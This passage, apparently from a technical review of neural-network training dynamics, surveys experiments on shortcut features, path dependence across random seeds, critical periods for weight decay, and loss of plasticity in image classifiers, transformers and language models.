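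Shah and colleagues tested which half of the image a trained network used by replacing one half of each test image with the corresponding half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the digits reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, while replacing the vehicles made essentially no difference. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports a repeat of the test, in which accuracy was 48.05 per cent with the digits replaced and 99.85 per cent with the vehicles replaced.

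The networks could also rely on a simple feature when more reliable ones were available. In one synthetic dataset, they used only the simplest feature, even though it could classify at most 95 per cent of the examples correctly and each of the others could classify all of them. The digits and vehicles, by contrast, were equally reliable, because both always matched the label.

This exclusion depends on the architecture as well as the data. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used similar images and replaced the network's usual activation function with one optimised for the photographs. Networks with the new function learned from the photographs, although less well than networks trained on photographs with no simpler clue to the label. SGD therefore does not inevitably cause exclusion, but the researchers had to choose in advance which half of each image the network should use.

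### Present but unused

The replacement test measures only the network's output, so it could miss a feature that the hidden layers compute but the last layer gives almost no weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested for such features by keeping the other layers fixed and training a new last layer on a small set of images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. If the new layer can classify the images well, the information it needs must already be in the layers below.

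They also tested networks trained on Waterbirds with images in which the birds stood against plain grey, so that the background gave nothing away.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
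| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was never trained on a bird against the wrong background, yet it could classify birds almost as well as a network trained only on birds. But all these networks were first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and had probably learned useful bird features from it. The table therefore shows that a shortcut need not erase features a network already has, but gives less information about whether new features can form alongside a shortcut.

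In a second set of experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch. Each image again had a digit on top, as the shortcut, and a harder feature below, which was a digit from a different pair, an item of clothing or a vehicle. When the shortcut always predicted the label, the network's worst-group accuracy was zero on all three tasks. The researchers then trained a classifier on the network's last convolutional layer, using data in which the two halves of the image were unrelated. This classifier identified the lower digits and the clothing with high accuracy, so the network had represented them without using them.

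The exception was the vehicles, which the classifier recovered much less well when the digit always matched the label. When the digit matched 99 per cent of the time, the classifier could recover the vehicles almost as accurately as with a network trained on vehicles alone. This fits the calculation in the previous section that an imperfect shortcut delays a rival, while a perfect one can stop it.

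The experiment with bits showed that a classifier can read some features even from an untrained network, so recovering a feature in these tests doesn't prove that training built it. Kirichenko and colleagues compared their results with an additional baseline and concluded that the networks had learned a meaningful representation of the harder feature. They acknowledged that other researchers have constructed datasets on which networks do suppress a useful feature.

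### Why a new last layer helps

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that last-layer retraining works mainly because the new data contain a better balance of groups, such as more water birds on land. When the new data had the same balance as the training data, a fresh last layer did no better on the worst group than the original. This is evidence against the idea that, in a network that already has the right features, the original last layer is stuck with a preference it formed early.

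Earlier studies had reported gains even without deliberately balanced groups. Hill and colleagues attribute most of these gains to indirect balancing, for example from equalising the class sizes or giving more weight to examples the first network got wrong. Their measurements did not support the explanation they had initially expected, that the features of each class collapse to a single point during training and the retrained layer benefits from data that have not collapsed.

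The fresh layer had no earlier training, but when trained on the same mixture of data it did just as badly on the worst group. At this layer, the reliance on the shortcut seems to come from the data and the features below, and can be explained without an early preference persisting in the layer's weights. The layers below are still those of the original run, so early training may influence the new layer indirectly by making the shortcut's signal large.

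Last-layer retraining also cannot recover features that the lower layers failed to learn. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) applied two retraining methods of this kind to a network trained with spectral decoupling, a penalty on large outputs that should help slower features develop. It reports that better feature learning and later retraining are complementary. If ordinary training always left every useful feature in the lower layers, improving those layers would have added little.

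### Blocking the strongest components

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, again used the digits and vehicles to test whether blocking the easy feature would make a network learn the hard one. His method splits each weight matrix into components, each linking one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs, and ranks them by strength.

He first trained a four-layer network in the ordinary way and recorded the input patterns of the three strongest components in each weight matrix. He then started again with a new network that could not use those patterns. If V is the matrix whose columns are the recorded patterns and G is the gradient for a weight matrix, training replaced G with

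G(I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. This removes any part of the update that would respond to a recorded pattern. Yunis applied the same operation to the weights themselves, added three more patterns per matrix after each round, and repeated the process many times.

In the early rounds, swapping the digits between classes caused errors on nearly every image, while swapping the vehicles changed almost nothing. In later rounds, the networks came to depend heavily on the vehicles, and swapping them caused errors on more than 60 per cent of images. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell, because the vehicles, the harder feature, were also harder to generalise from.

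The two strongest components of the original network's first layer were digit detectors, and the half that received the photographs carried little signal, so this result is not evidence that the network contained a strong but unused vehicle detector. Only new networks came to rely on the vehicles, after Yunis had blocked the components that earlier networks relied on. The experiment shows that the architecture could have used the vehicles and that ordinary training did not lead it to do so. It does not show that a network already using digits would switch.

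Yunis also trained linear classifiers on the networks' middle layers. They identified the vehicle with 65.1 per cent accuracy for networks from early rounds and 69.3 per cent for networks from late rounds. Since a linear classifier reaches 68.9 per cent from the photographs alone, the middle layers of the early networks probably made the vehicles no easier to recognise than the raw pixels did. Even the improvement in late rounds may mean only that the networks preserved more of the original image. (The comparison is rough, because the classifiers were trained under different conditions.)

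### Whether the room has run out

Yunis's results are evidence against a shortage of capacity as the explanation. Each round removed directions that the next network could have used, so later networks had less capacity, yet they used the vehicles more. The first network must therefore have had enough capacity for a vehicle detector, but training didn't produce one because using the digits had already removed the error.

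The share of variance a feature explains is also a poor measure of how much room it uses. In the formula for R², the predicted activity is fv, which varies along a single direction, v, as f changes. So in a layer of 64 units, a feature could explain 90 per cent of the variance and leave 63 other directions available. Lampinen and colleagues point out that their simple network produces only two answers, so all but two directions in its final hidden layer must be irrelevant to those answers. If a lack of room had caused the hard feature's small share, widening the network should have increased that share, but width made little difference.

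A larger network does not necessarily use its extra capacity to learn features that a smaller one missed. Yunis compared one wide image classifier of about 181 million weights with ten narrower ones of 11 million weights each, all trained on the same data. He trained linear classifiers on their representations to perform a different image task. Accuracy was 25.1 per cent with the wide network and 29.8 per cent with the ten narrow networks combined. The combined representation was wider, which probably accounts for some of the gain, but the ten networks had fewer weights in total. Blocking the strongest components did not clearly improve on ordinary repeated training in this larger setting, where accuracy was 30.4 per cent. Yunis suspects that the new networks relearned the same features in a rearranged form.

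A network can still run out of capacity. If the linear network discussed earlier has fewer hidden units than the task has components, it cannot learn the weakest ones. To attribute a missing feature to a lack of capacity, one would want to show that the feature appears when the network gets more units or when its existing units are freed.

Superposition makes the limit less definite, because a layer can store more features than it has units, although they interfere with each other. For example, two units can store three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −0.5. A unit that outputs zero for negative sums removes these false signals. When two features are active together, each with strength 1, each reads as only 0.5. If each feature is active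 on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, an active feature overlaps with at least one of the others about 2 per cent of the time. This rises to 75 per cent if each is active on half the inputs.

Superposition can also hide a feature from the measurements described above. Lampinen and colleagues note that their regressions could miss a hard feature if the network stored it in combination with the noise bits. Variance share is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent when the share is low, or that no room remains for other features when it is high. A feature that is active on half of all inputs, like the easy one in their experiment, is poorly suited to sharing a direction with other features because it would frequently interfere with them. It may need its own direction, but it needs only one regardless of how much variance it explains.

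## Experiments on whether early training fixes the final solution

To find out whether early patterns last, researchers change the beginning of training, leave the rest alone and compare the final networks.

### Path dependence and how to test for it

When path dependence is strong, the details of early training influence which circuits form later. When it is weak, different runs end in much the same solution. Researchers can test for it in three ways:

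- Train several networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and usually the order of the data, and see whether they end in different solutions.
- Examine a network partway through training and see whether its state predicts the final one.
- Change something briefly near the start, return to ordinary training, and see whether the effect lasts.

These tests can give conflicting results. If networks keep switching between two solutions during training, different seeds may end with different solutions, even though inspecting a network halfway through doesn't help predict which one it will end with.

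Differences between seeds are also not enough to establish entrenchment. Suppose a network has two pathways, either of which could produce the correct output, 1, by itself. Each pathway multiplies three equal weights, so their outputs are a³ and b³. With the loss ½(1 − a³ − b³)², the weights follow

da/dt = a²(1 − a³ − b³) and db/dt = b²(1 − a³ − b³)

If a starts at 0.012 and b at 0.010, the first pathway ends up supplying more than 99.9 per cent of the output. Swapping the starting values makes the second pathway dominate instead. The initial weights alone determine which pathway dominates, but the other would have worked equally well, so the dominant pathway is not entrenched.

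The winning pathway becomes clear long before the loss falls much. When a reaches 0.1, the first pathway's output is already 19 times its rival's, but the loss has fallen by only 0.2 per cent. At that point, an observer could predict the result from the weights but not from the loss alone.

Better evidence for entrenchment would show that some seeds end in worse solutions than others, and that the worse solutions last because they formed first.

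### Two ways to sort a list

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers. Each network had two layers with one attention head each. The networks were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights.

Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks to sort 16 numbers, and every network learned to do it perfectly. When they then removed the second layer's attention, some networks still sorted every list correctly, while others got almost none right. Each network had evidently learned one of two algorithms, a single-stage one that needs only the first layer's attention or a two-stage one that needs attention in both layers.

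Only the two-stage networks could sort longer lists. Single-stage networks have trouble with numbers that are close together, and longer lists contain more of these. If the numbers come from 1 to 128, the average gap between neighbours in sorted order is about 7.6 in a list of 16, about 2 in a list of 64, and exactly 1 in a list of 128.

Small changes to the initial weights were enough to determine the algorithm. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 100 networks at each setting.

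| Initial scale, layer 1 | Initial scale, layer 2 | Networks that learned the two-stage algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

They suggest that a layer with larger initial weights gets larger gradients and develops first. If the first layer then solves the task alone, the error disappears before the second layer's attention becomes useful, which would be gradient starvation between layers. This explanation fits the observation that, in single-stage networks, the second layer almost never attends to the number the network is about to output.

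The experiment is strong evidence that initial weights can determine the final solution. It is weaker evidence that an early pattern determines it, because Gatmiry and colleagues offer their account of which layer develops first only as a plausible explanation. They also leave open whether one can reliably predict the algorithm early in training.

The algorithm that used less of the network sometimes did better. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, single-stage networks performed better on longer lists. On a third task, making change with the largest coin that fits, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to do better, but the networks did not fall into two clear groups.

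Changing the task or the network's size could also remove most of the variation between seeds. Nearly all networks trained to sort numbers up to 64 were single-stage, but most of those trained on numbers up to 512 were two-stage. With numbers up to 256, widening the network from 32 to 80 units reduced the share of two-stage networks from 100 per cent to zero. Path dependence was therefore strongest at intermediate settings, where neither algorithm had a large advantage.

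*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few coordinates can describe the training of a simplified transformer on inductive reasoning tasks. When several induction circuits could solve the task, the initial weights determined which one the transformer learned. Sharp boundaries separated the starting points that led to each circuit, so a tiny change in the initial weights could switch the outcome only near a boundary. Musat and colleagues proved that a network whose weights start within this reduced description stays there during training. Their experiments suggest, but do not prove, that training also brings other networks into it.

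### Runs that settle on a rule and runs that do not

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) compared training runs with different random seeds on a grammar task. The network had to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog that can bark will run" into "Will the dog that can bark run?" The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb, here "will", to the front. A cruder rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, which gives "Can the dog that bark will run?"

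Both rules gave the right answer to every training question. They disagreed on every test question, so a network that always used the grammatical rule would score 100 per cent and one that always used the cruder rule would score zero.

Training also included copying statements. In some statements, such as "the dog that can bark will run", a clause separates the subject from its verb. When none of the copied statements had such a clause, the networks from all 50 seeds failed to learn the grammatical rule, but when all of them did, the networks strongly favoured it. The copied statements therefore had a large influence on which rule the networks learned, even though those statements never directly showed which auxiliary to move in a question.

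With some mixtures of statements, the result also depended on the seed. Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps and measured the average size of the change in accuracy between tests. Runs with little change ended at either 100 per cent or zero on the test questions. In other runs, accuracy on these questions swung back and forth throughout training. Accuracy on ordinary questions was perfect for every seed.

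This supports the premise that the loss does not determine how a network behaves beyond its training data. It is less clear evidence of entrenchment, because the rule a network ends up with is not necessarily the one it learned first. Earlier researchers had found that transformers can switch from the cruder rule to the grammatical one after long training. The unstable runs are also evidence that the first rule to form does not always persist.

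### Briefly suppressing syntactic attention

Researchers can come closer to isolating the effect of an early pattern by temporarily preventing it from forming than by comparing seeds. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) did this with BERT, a masked language model, which learns to predict hidden words from the words around them.

In ordinary training, some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object. This syntactic attention appears abruptly during a steep fall in the loss. Soon afterwards, the model gets much better at distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

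Chen and colleagues controlled this pattern by changing the loss to

prediction loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ encourages it. In some runs, λ was 0.001 for the first 3,000 steps and zero after that.

| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar accuracy at 100,000 steps | Grammar accuracy at 300,000 steps |
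|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |

Brief suppression improved the model at 100,000 steps, but the advantage had disappeared by 300,000. The early gain may be slightly inflated because Chen and colleagues tried several suppression lengths and chose the one with the lowest loss at 100,000 steps. Each figure is an average over three seeds.

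The brief suppression had a lasting effect on the models' behaviour, but not on their quality. Their outputs still differed more from those of ordinary models than ordinary models' outputs differed from each other. Their internal representations, however, ended up about as similar to those of ordinary models as two ordinary models' representations are to each other.

At about 6,000 steps, a model that can't use syntactic attention begins to learn an alternative strategy, which seems to rely more on distant words. If the researchers lifted the penalty on syntactic attention well before this, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. If they lifted it much later, syntactic attention never rose suddenly, and the model did worse than one trained without the penalty. The worst time to lift the penalty was while the model was learning the alternative strategy.

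This is perhaps the best evidence here for entrenchment in a language model. The alternative strategy formed at a known time, and the model failed to develop syntactic attention after the penalty ended, although the same architecture could reach a lower loss with syntactic attention. But Chen and colleagues compared the lengths of suppression at 100,000 steps, and the gain from brief suppression disappeared after that point, so the damage from longer suppression might also shrink with more training. The alternative strategy also got its lead from an artificial penalty, so we can't infer from this result how often a worse strategy gets ahead in ordinary training.

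Removing a pattern from a finished network is not enough to show that the network needed it to learn. Chen and colleagues point out that a pattern may stop being useful but become so entangled with other parts of the network that removing it still harms performance. Their experiment avoided this problem by suppressing syntactic attention during training, and it showed that the model's grammatical ability depended on that attention.

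### An early rule that causes a delay

An early pattern may slow the learning of a better one without preventing it. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences in which each token depends only on the token before it. The transition probabilities differ between sequences, so the network has to infer them from each sequence.

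Suppose that in one sequence A is followed by B 90 per cent of the time, and B is followed by A 30 per cent of the time. About a quarter of the tokens will then be A. A one-token rule, which uses only how often each token occurs, gives B a probability of 75 per cent at every position. A two-token rule, which uses how often each token follows the current one, gives B 90 per cent after A and 70 per cent after B.

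The transformers learned the one-token rule quickly and stayed near it for a long time. They then switched rapidly to the two-token rule, and their predictions became close to the best possible.

To test whether the one-token rule was a useful stage or a distraction, Edelman and colleagues trained other networks on sequences where the rule was useless. For example, if A and B each follow the other 90 per cent of the time, both tokens are equally common, so counting them doesn't help predict the next one. Networks trained on such sequences learned the two-token rule much faster, even when the researchers tested them on the original kind of sequence. The new sequences also differed in other ways, so part of this gain may have come from their being better training examples.

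Analysis of a simplified model suggests why the delay occurs. The solution needs one layer that looks back one token and another that matches the current token with earlier ones. At first the gradient pushes the matching layer in the right direction but gives the look-back layer little useful information. It favours looking at the current token, which produces something like the one-token rule. The look-back layer starts to learn properly only after the matching layer has made some progress.

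The one-token rule therefore slowed the learning of the two-token rule, whereas the early terms in the staircase functions of Abbe and colleagues sped up the learning of later terms. A plausible reason is that a network learning a staircase function can build on the terms it has already learned, while the one-token rule contains little that helps a network learn the two-token rule. All the networks eventually learned the two-token rule, so the one-token rule was not entrenched over the full length of training, although it would have appeared to be in a run that stopped during the plateau.

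### When weight decay makes a difference

Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, tested whether the timing of weight decay determines whether a network memorises or learns a general rule. Each example contained one of 16 symbols and two instructions from a set of eight. Each instruction was a fixed rearrangement of the 16 symbols, and the network had to apply the two instructions in order. Training covered 45 of the 64 possible pairs. A network could memorise those pairs or learn each instruction separately, but only learning the instructions separately would help with the other 19 pairs.

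The networks trained for 20,000 steps. Ali applied weight decay during one quarter of training, at four times the strength used in runs with decay throughout, so the total amount was the same.

| When weight decay was active | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.15 |
| First quarter | 0.15 |
| Second quarter | 0.93 |
| Last quarter | 0.74 |
| Throughout | 0.91 |

Ali concludes that a network settles on either memorising or reasoning during a short window of training. On this account, weight decay in the first quarter of training has no effect because neither solution has formed yet.

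Ali's finer measurements do not fit this explanation well. Starting the window at step 400 instead of step 0 raised accuracy from 0.15 to 0.93, even though the two windows shared 4,600 of their 5,000 steps. Either strong weight decay in the first 400 steps lowered accuracy, or the extra 400 steps at the end raised it. Either way, the failure of the first-quarter window is not good evidence that nearly all of that period is unimportant.

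The result for the last quarter also counts against the claim that early training fixes the final solution. After 15,000 steps without weight decay, the networks' accuracy on unseen pairs was no higher than 0.17, so they had presumably memorised the training pairs by then. Memorisation persisted if weight decay was never added, but adding it at that point still raised accuracy to 0.74.

The effect of timing remained when Ali used plain SGD with momentum instead of a variant of Adam. With SGD, accuracy was 0.99 when weight decay was applied in the second quarter of training and 0.32 when it was applied in the first. With four layers instead of two, applying weight decay in the middle of training gave an accuracy of only about 0.5, and results varied a lot between seeds. Most settings had only three seeds.

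Two other tasks did not show the effect. On modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, networks generalised with either schedule. They took about 700 steps with constant weight decay and about 3,500 with weight decay applied between 10 and 60 per cent of the way through training. SCAN, the other task, requires networks to turn written commands into sequences of actions, including commands that use the word "jump" in new combinations. No schedule produced any fully correct sequences. Ali suggests that timing matters only when a network can reach both a memorising solution and a general one.

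### An aid that has to fade

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, tested whether networks can outgrow an aid that helps them early on. Their networks read a list of keys and values and then had to recall the value that went with a given key. The aid changed how strongly one token attends to another:

attention score = ordinary score + g × positional bias

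The positional bias depends on the distance between the two tokens, and g is a gate between 0 and 1. Networks with a learned gate reached an accuracy of 0.77. When Yang and colleagues then set the gate to zero, accuracy fell to 0.10. Other training schedules gave very different results.

| Training schedule | Accuracy without the aid |
|---|---|
| Aid available throughout | 0.10 |
| No aid at any point | 0.09 |
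| Aid faded out between steps 600 and 1,050 | 0.73 |
| Aid switched off at step 600 | 0.10 |
| Aid switched off at step 1,050 | 0.29 |
| Aid available throughout, then 2,550 more steps without it | 0.18 |

Because the fade and the abrupt switch at step 1,050 both left 2,550 steps without the aid, their different results are good evidence of path dependence. The fade also worked when it began anywhere between steps 400 and 800, but removing the aid in two jumps gave only 0.21.

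In the last row, the network barely recovered after losing the aid it had come to depend on, but networks that never had the aid did even worse. The task seems to be very hard to learn without help, and the earlier reliance on the aid may not have made it any harder. Distinguishing entrenchment from the difficulty of the task would require a task that a fresh network can learn without the aid but a dependent network can't.

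Linear regression, in which the network had to infer a formula from examples, comes closer to such a task, because networks could learn it without the aid. Networks trained without the aid had a loss of 0.072, compared with 0.065 for those trained with the fade. When Yang and colleagues removed the aid from networks that had kept it throughout training, the loss was 0.130. These networks depended on the aid, but further training might have removed that dependence.

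The positive results come from artificial recall and sequence tasks and from networks with at most about 265,000 weights. They show that a temporary aid can help a network find a solution that lasts after the aid is gone. An early pattern can therefore shape the final network by helping training reach a better circuit, as well as by hindering it.

### Starting from memorised random labels

A more severe intervention is to start ordinary training from a bad solution. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2020) trained image classifiers on random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising, and then trained the same networks on the correct labels.

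After a network had memorised random labels, SGD without explicit regularisation fitted the correct labels, but the network did poorly on new images. The same architecture could do better from an ordinary random start, so the early memorisation did lasting harm. Explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, prevented this harm.

This fits the third premise. Regularisation continues to change the weights after the error is gone, and can penalise a complicated solution more than a simpler one that fits equally well. Ali's result for the last quarter of training may have a similar explanation. Entrenchment in these cases depends on the whole training procedure, and adding a penalty can remove it even when the data and architecture stay the same.

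### Predicting the final network partway through

Few of these experiments test whether an inspection in the middle of training predicts the end. Ali did so across 40 runs with five strengths of weight decay. The measurement, taken a fifth of the way through, estimated how many components each attention layer's value matrix was using:

(sum of component strengths)² / (sum of squared strengths)

Two equally strong components give a value of 2, while strengths of 1 and 0.1 give about 1.2.

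The measurement had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with final accuracy on unseen pairs. Runs with intermediate values, between about 28 and 36, tended to do well, and runs with high or low values did badly. But most of this pattern follows the strength of weight decay. The measurement averaged 42.4 in runs with no weight decay, 32.5 with the best setting and 21.6 with the strongest. A developer already knows the weight decay setting, so a more useful test would be whether the measurement predicts which runs succeed under the same setting.

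Almost any single check of behaviour would be unreliable in the oscillating runs that Qin and colleagues found, because accuracy on the test questions could be high at one point and low a few thousand steps later. Checks of internal structure can also come too early. In the networks that Yang and colleagues trained with a fading aid, the heads needed for recall became important only after the aid had gone, at around step 1,200. Different heads took on this role in each of the three seeds, but the timing was the same, so an observer could have predicted roughly when the circuit would appear without knowing which heads would form it.

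### From small networks to large ones

Most of the clearest examples of path dependence come from small networks trained on tasks designed to have two distinct solutions. Both solutions often fit the training data perfectly, so switching from one to the other would not lower the loss. A language model trained on ordinary text usually still has errors to reduce when training stops, so its early patterns, like imperfect shortcuts, should more often delay competing patterns than exclude them.

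Repeated runs of larger models are broadly consistent with this. Chen and colleagues examined five runs with intermediate checkpoints from MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT models trained with different seeds. In all five, syntactic attention rose sharply and levelled off within the first 20,000 steps. The checkpoints were too far apart to show the exact timing, but there was no sign that any of the seeds took a different route.

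*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 training runs of language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training dynamics were generally very consistent across seeds and sizes, apart from a few outlier runs. This makes it less likely that ordinary pretraining often leads to radically different solutions, at least at these sizes. Much larger models are too expensive to train many times, so there is little direct evidence about them.

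Networks with similar training curves can still differ in ways that matter under new conditions. In the sorting and grammar experiments, researchers found the different solutions only by removing parts of the networks or testing them on unusual inputs. Repeated runs of large models would need similar tests before their agreement could count as strong evidence against path dependence.

Different seeds can also agree on a poor solution. In the sorting experiments, widening the network made the runs more consistent because every run then produced a single-stage network, and those were the networks that failed on longer lists.

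## How earlier training makes later learning harder

The second half of the fourth premise is that early patterns become hard to remove. Researchers can test this by training a network on one thing and then another, and such experiments have found three effects. In loss of plasticity, the network learns the new material less well than a fresh network would. In reversion, a network that has been fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, more specialised dataset) returns towards its old behaviour. In fragility, fine-tuning damages the network's old abilities unusually easily. Loss of plasticity and reversion resemble entrenchment, but fragility is closer to the opposite, because a fragile pattern is easy to remove.

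### Networks that learn less well than fresh ones

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) trained image classifiers on blurred photographs, then on sharp ones. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the early blur caused a lasting loss of accuracy, but that starting with upside-down photographs did not. Upside-down photographs still contain fine detail, so the lowest layers can learn detectors that remain useful later.

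In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2020) trained networks on part of a dataset and then on all of it. These networks fitted the training data but did worse on new images than networks trained on the full dataset from scratch. The same architecture could therefore reach a better solution, but the earlier training made it less likely to do so.

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues found a similar effect in language models trained on ordinary text and then on computer code. Pretraining on text helped when code was scarce, but when code was plentiful, small pretrained models could do worse than models trained on code alone. The researchers called this "ossification".

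The effect can also build up over many tasks. In a 2024 *Nature* paper that made loss of plasticity widely known, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues studied long series of tasks, each requiring a network to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear classifier.

All four results show that a network's earlier training can hurt its later learning, but none identifies a particular early pattern as the obstacle.

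### How a network could lose plasticity

One proposed cause is inactive units. Suppose a ReLU unit receives an input x between 0 and 1, and outputs the sum 2x − 1 when it is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit is active when x is above 0.5. If a large update changes the sum to 2x − 2.5, the sum is negative for every input and the unit is never active. The slope of the loss with respect to the unit's weights is then zero, so only a change in the layers below can make the unit active again.

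Growing weights could also slow learning. Many networks rescale a layer's activity to a standard size, so multiplying the layer's weights by a constant c leaves its output unchanged. But it divides the gradient, and therefore the SGD step, by c. Because the weights are also c times larger, the step is 1/c² as large relative to them. If the weights double, for example, each step changes their direction about a quarter as much.

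A third possible explanation is falling rank. The rank of a layer's activity is the number of independent directions in which it varies. If a layer has two units and both compute x₁ + x₂, its rank is 1, and the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same activity. The layers above can't produce different outputs for these inputs, so learning a new task that depends on the difference requires changes to this layer or the ones below it. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) lists rank among the explanations in earlier research, along with inactive units, large weights and the curvature of the loss.

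In transformers, attention can saturate. An attention head gives each token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If a token has weight p, the slope of that weight with respect to the token's score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A head that already attends almost entirely to one token therefore receives only a small gradient for shifting its attention to other tokens, even if the loss is large.

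Unlike in gradient starvation, the error may still be large in all these cases, but the network responds to it poorly.

### Whether scale delays the loss

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding embeddings (the weights that represent individual tokens). Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, a copy of the model trained on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese. The researchers measured how quickly the copy's loss fell, then discarded it so that the main model never learned Vietnamese.

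At first, training on other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model began to learn it less efficiently. The decline started after the first cycle for the models with 5 million and 12 million parameters, and after the seventh for the model with 83 million. The researchers had reset the optimiser before each language, so its record of earlier gradients can't explain the decline.

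They fitted the start of the decline with a power law:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training. Doubling the model's size multiplies T by about 1.77. The law predicts a decline after 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters.

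In larger models the loss therefore comes later, but the delay grows more slowly than model size. If developers double the training data whenever they double a model's size, larger models will get closer to the predicted threshold. Some models may already be past it. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, while the law predicts a threshold of roughly 10 trillion for a model its size. But that prediction is for a model about 25 times larger than any in the experiment, and two of the eight models used to fit the law were arguably outliers.

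Three smaller models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages also eventually learned Vietnamese less efficiently, so abrupt changes of language were not necessary for this decline. The model with 27 million parameters fell below its first result after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time.

The measured effects were small. Over the whole experiment, the 53-million-parameter model's best result was only about 0.5 per cent better than its first, and when the researchers tested more frequently, differences between languages often hid the decline. This is evidence that the models gradually learned less efficiently, not that they reached a point where they could no longer learn Vietnamese.

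### Measurements inside the models and possible repairs

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also looked for three of the proposed causes, including dormant units, which they defined as units whose average activity was at most 1 per cent of the layer's average. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95 per cent of the units in one layer became dormant. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity of the three models they examined closely, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while learning kept getting worse.

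Weight size was no more reliable as a sign of declining ability to learn. The 106-million-parameter model's weights shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, while its ability to learn declined. The 53-million-parameter model's weights grew during the first seven cycles, while it was still improving.

The researchers called an attention head collapsed if its attention was about as narrow as an even split between two tokens, and lazy if it was about as broad as an even split among 500. Collapsed heads became more common in the 53-million-parameter model and less common in the 106-million-parameter one. Lazy heads became more common before the largest of the three models lost plasticity, and after the smallest did.

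No single measurement explained the decline, and the evidence from all of them is correlational. Several kinds of damage may combine to cause it, or they may all be symptoms of something else.

Resets are meant to repair the damage directly. Continual Backpropagation, from Dohare and colleagues, periodically gives new starting weights to units with low activity. Shrink-and-Perturb, from Ash and Adams, shrinks the weights and adds random noise. In a normalised layer, halving the weights would let the next SGD step change their direction four times as much, and the noise could move heads out of saturated states. Weight decay also limits weight growth, but these models lost plasticity even with a commonly used amount of it. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not test whether resets would restore their models' ability to learn Vietnamese.

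A network that loses plasticity may keep whatever patterns it has when learning slows, and these need not be the earliest ones. It may also forget old abilities while becoming worse at learning new ones.

### A forgotten first language

The experiment by Plantinga and colleagues shows how an early pattern can persist without doing harm. They modelled children who lose contact with their first language when they are adopted abroad. Korean-born adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands, for example, have no conscious memory of Korean but learn its sounds faster than people who never heard the language.

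The researchers trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched to another. One model trained on German for 8,400 updates and then on French. Within 4,000 updates of the switch, its accuracy at predicting German text had fallen to 25.9 per cent, close to the 25.4 per cent possible without useful audio.

The earlier training did not make French harder to learn. The model reached 80 per cent accuracy in 30 per cent fewer French updates than a model trained on French alone. After the same total number of updates, the two models reached 93.6 and 93.7 per cent accuracy.

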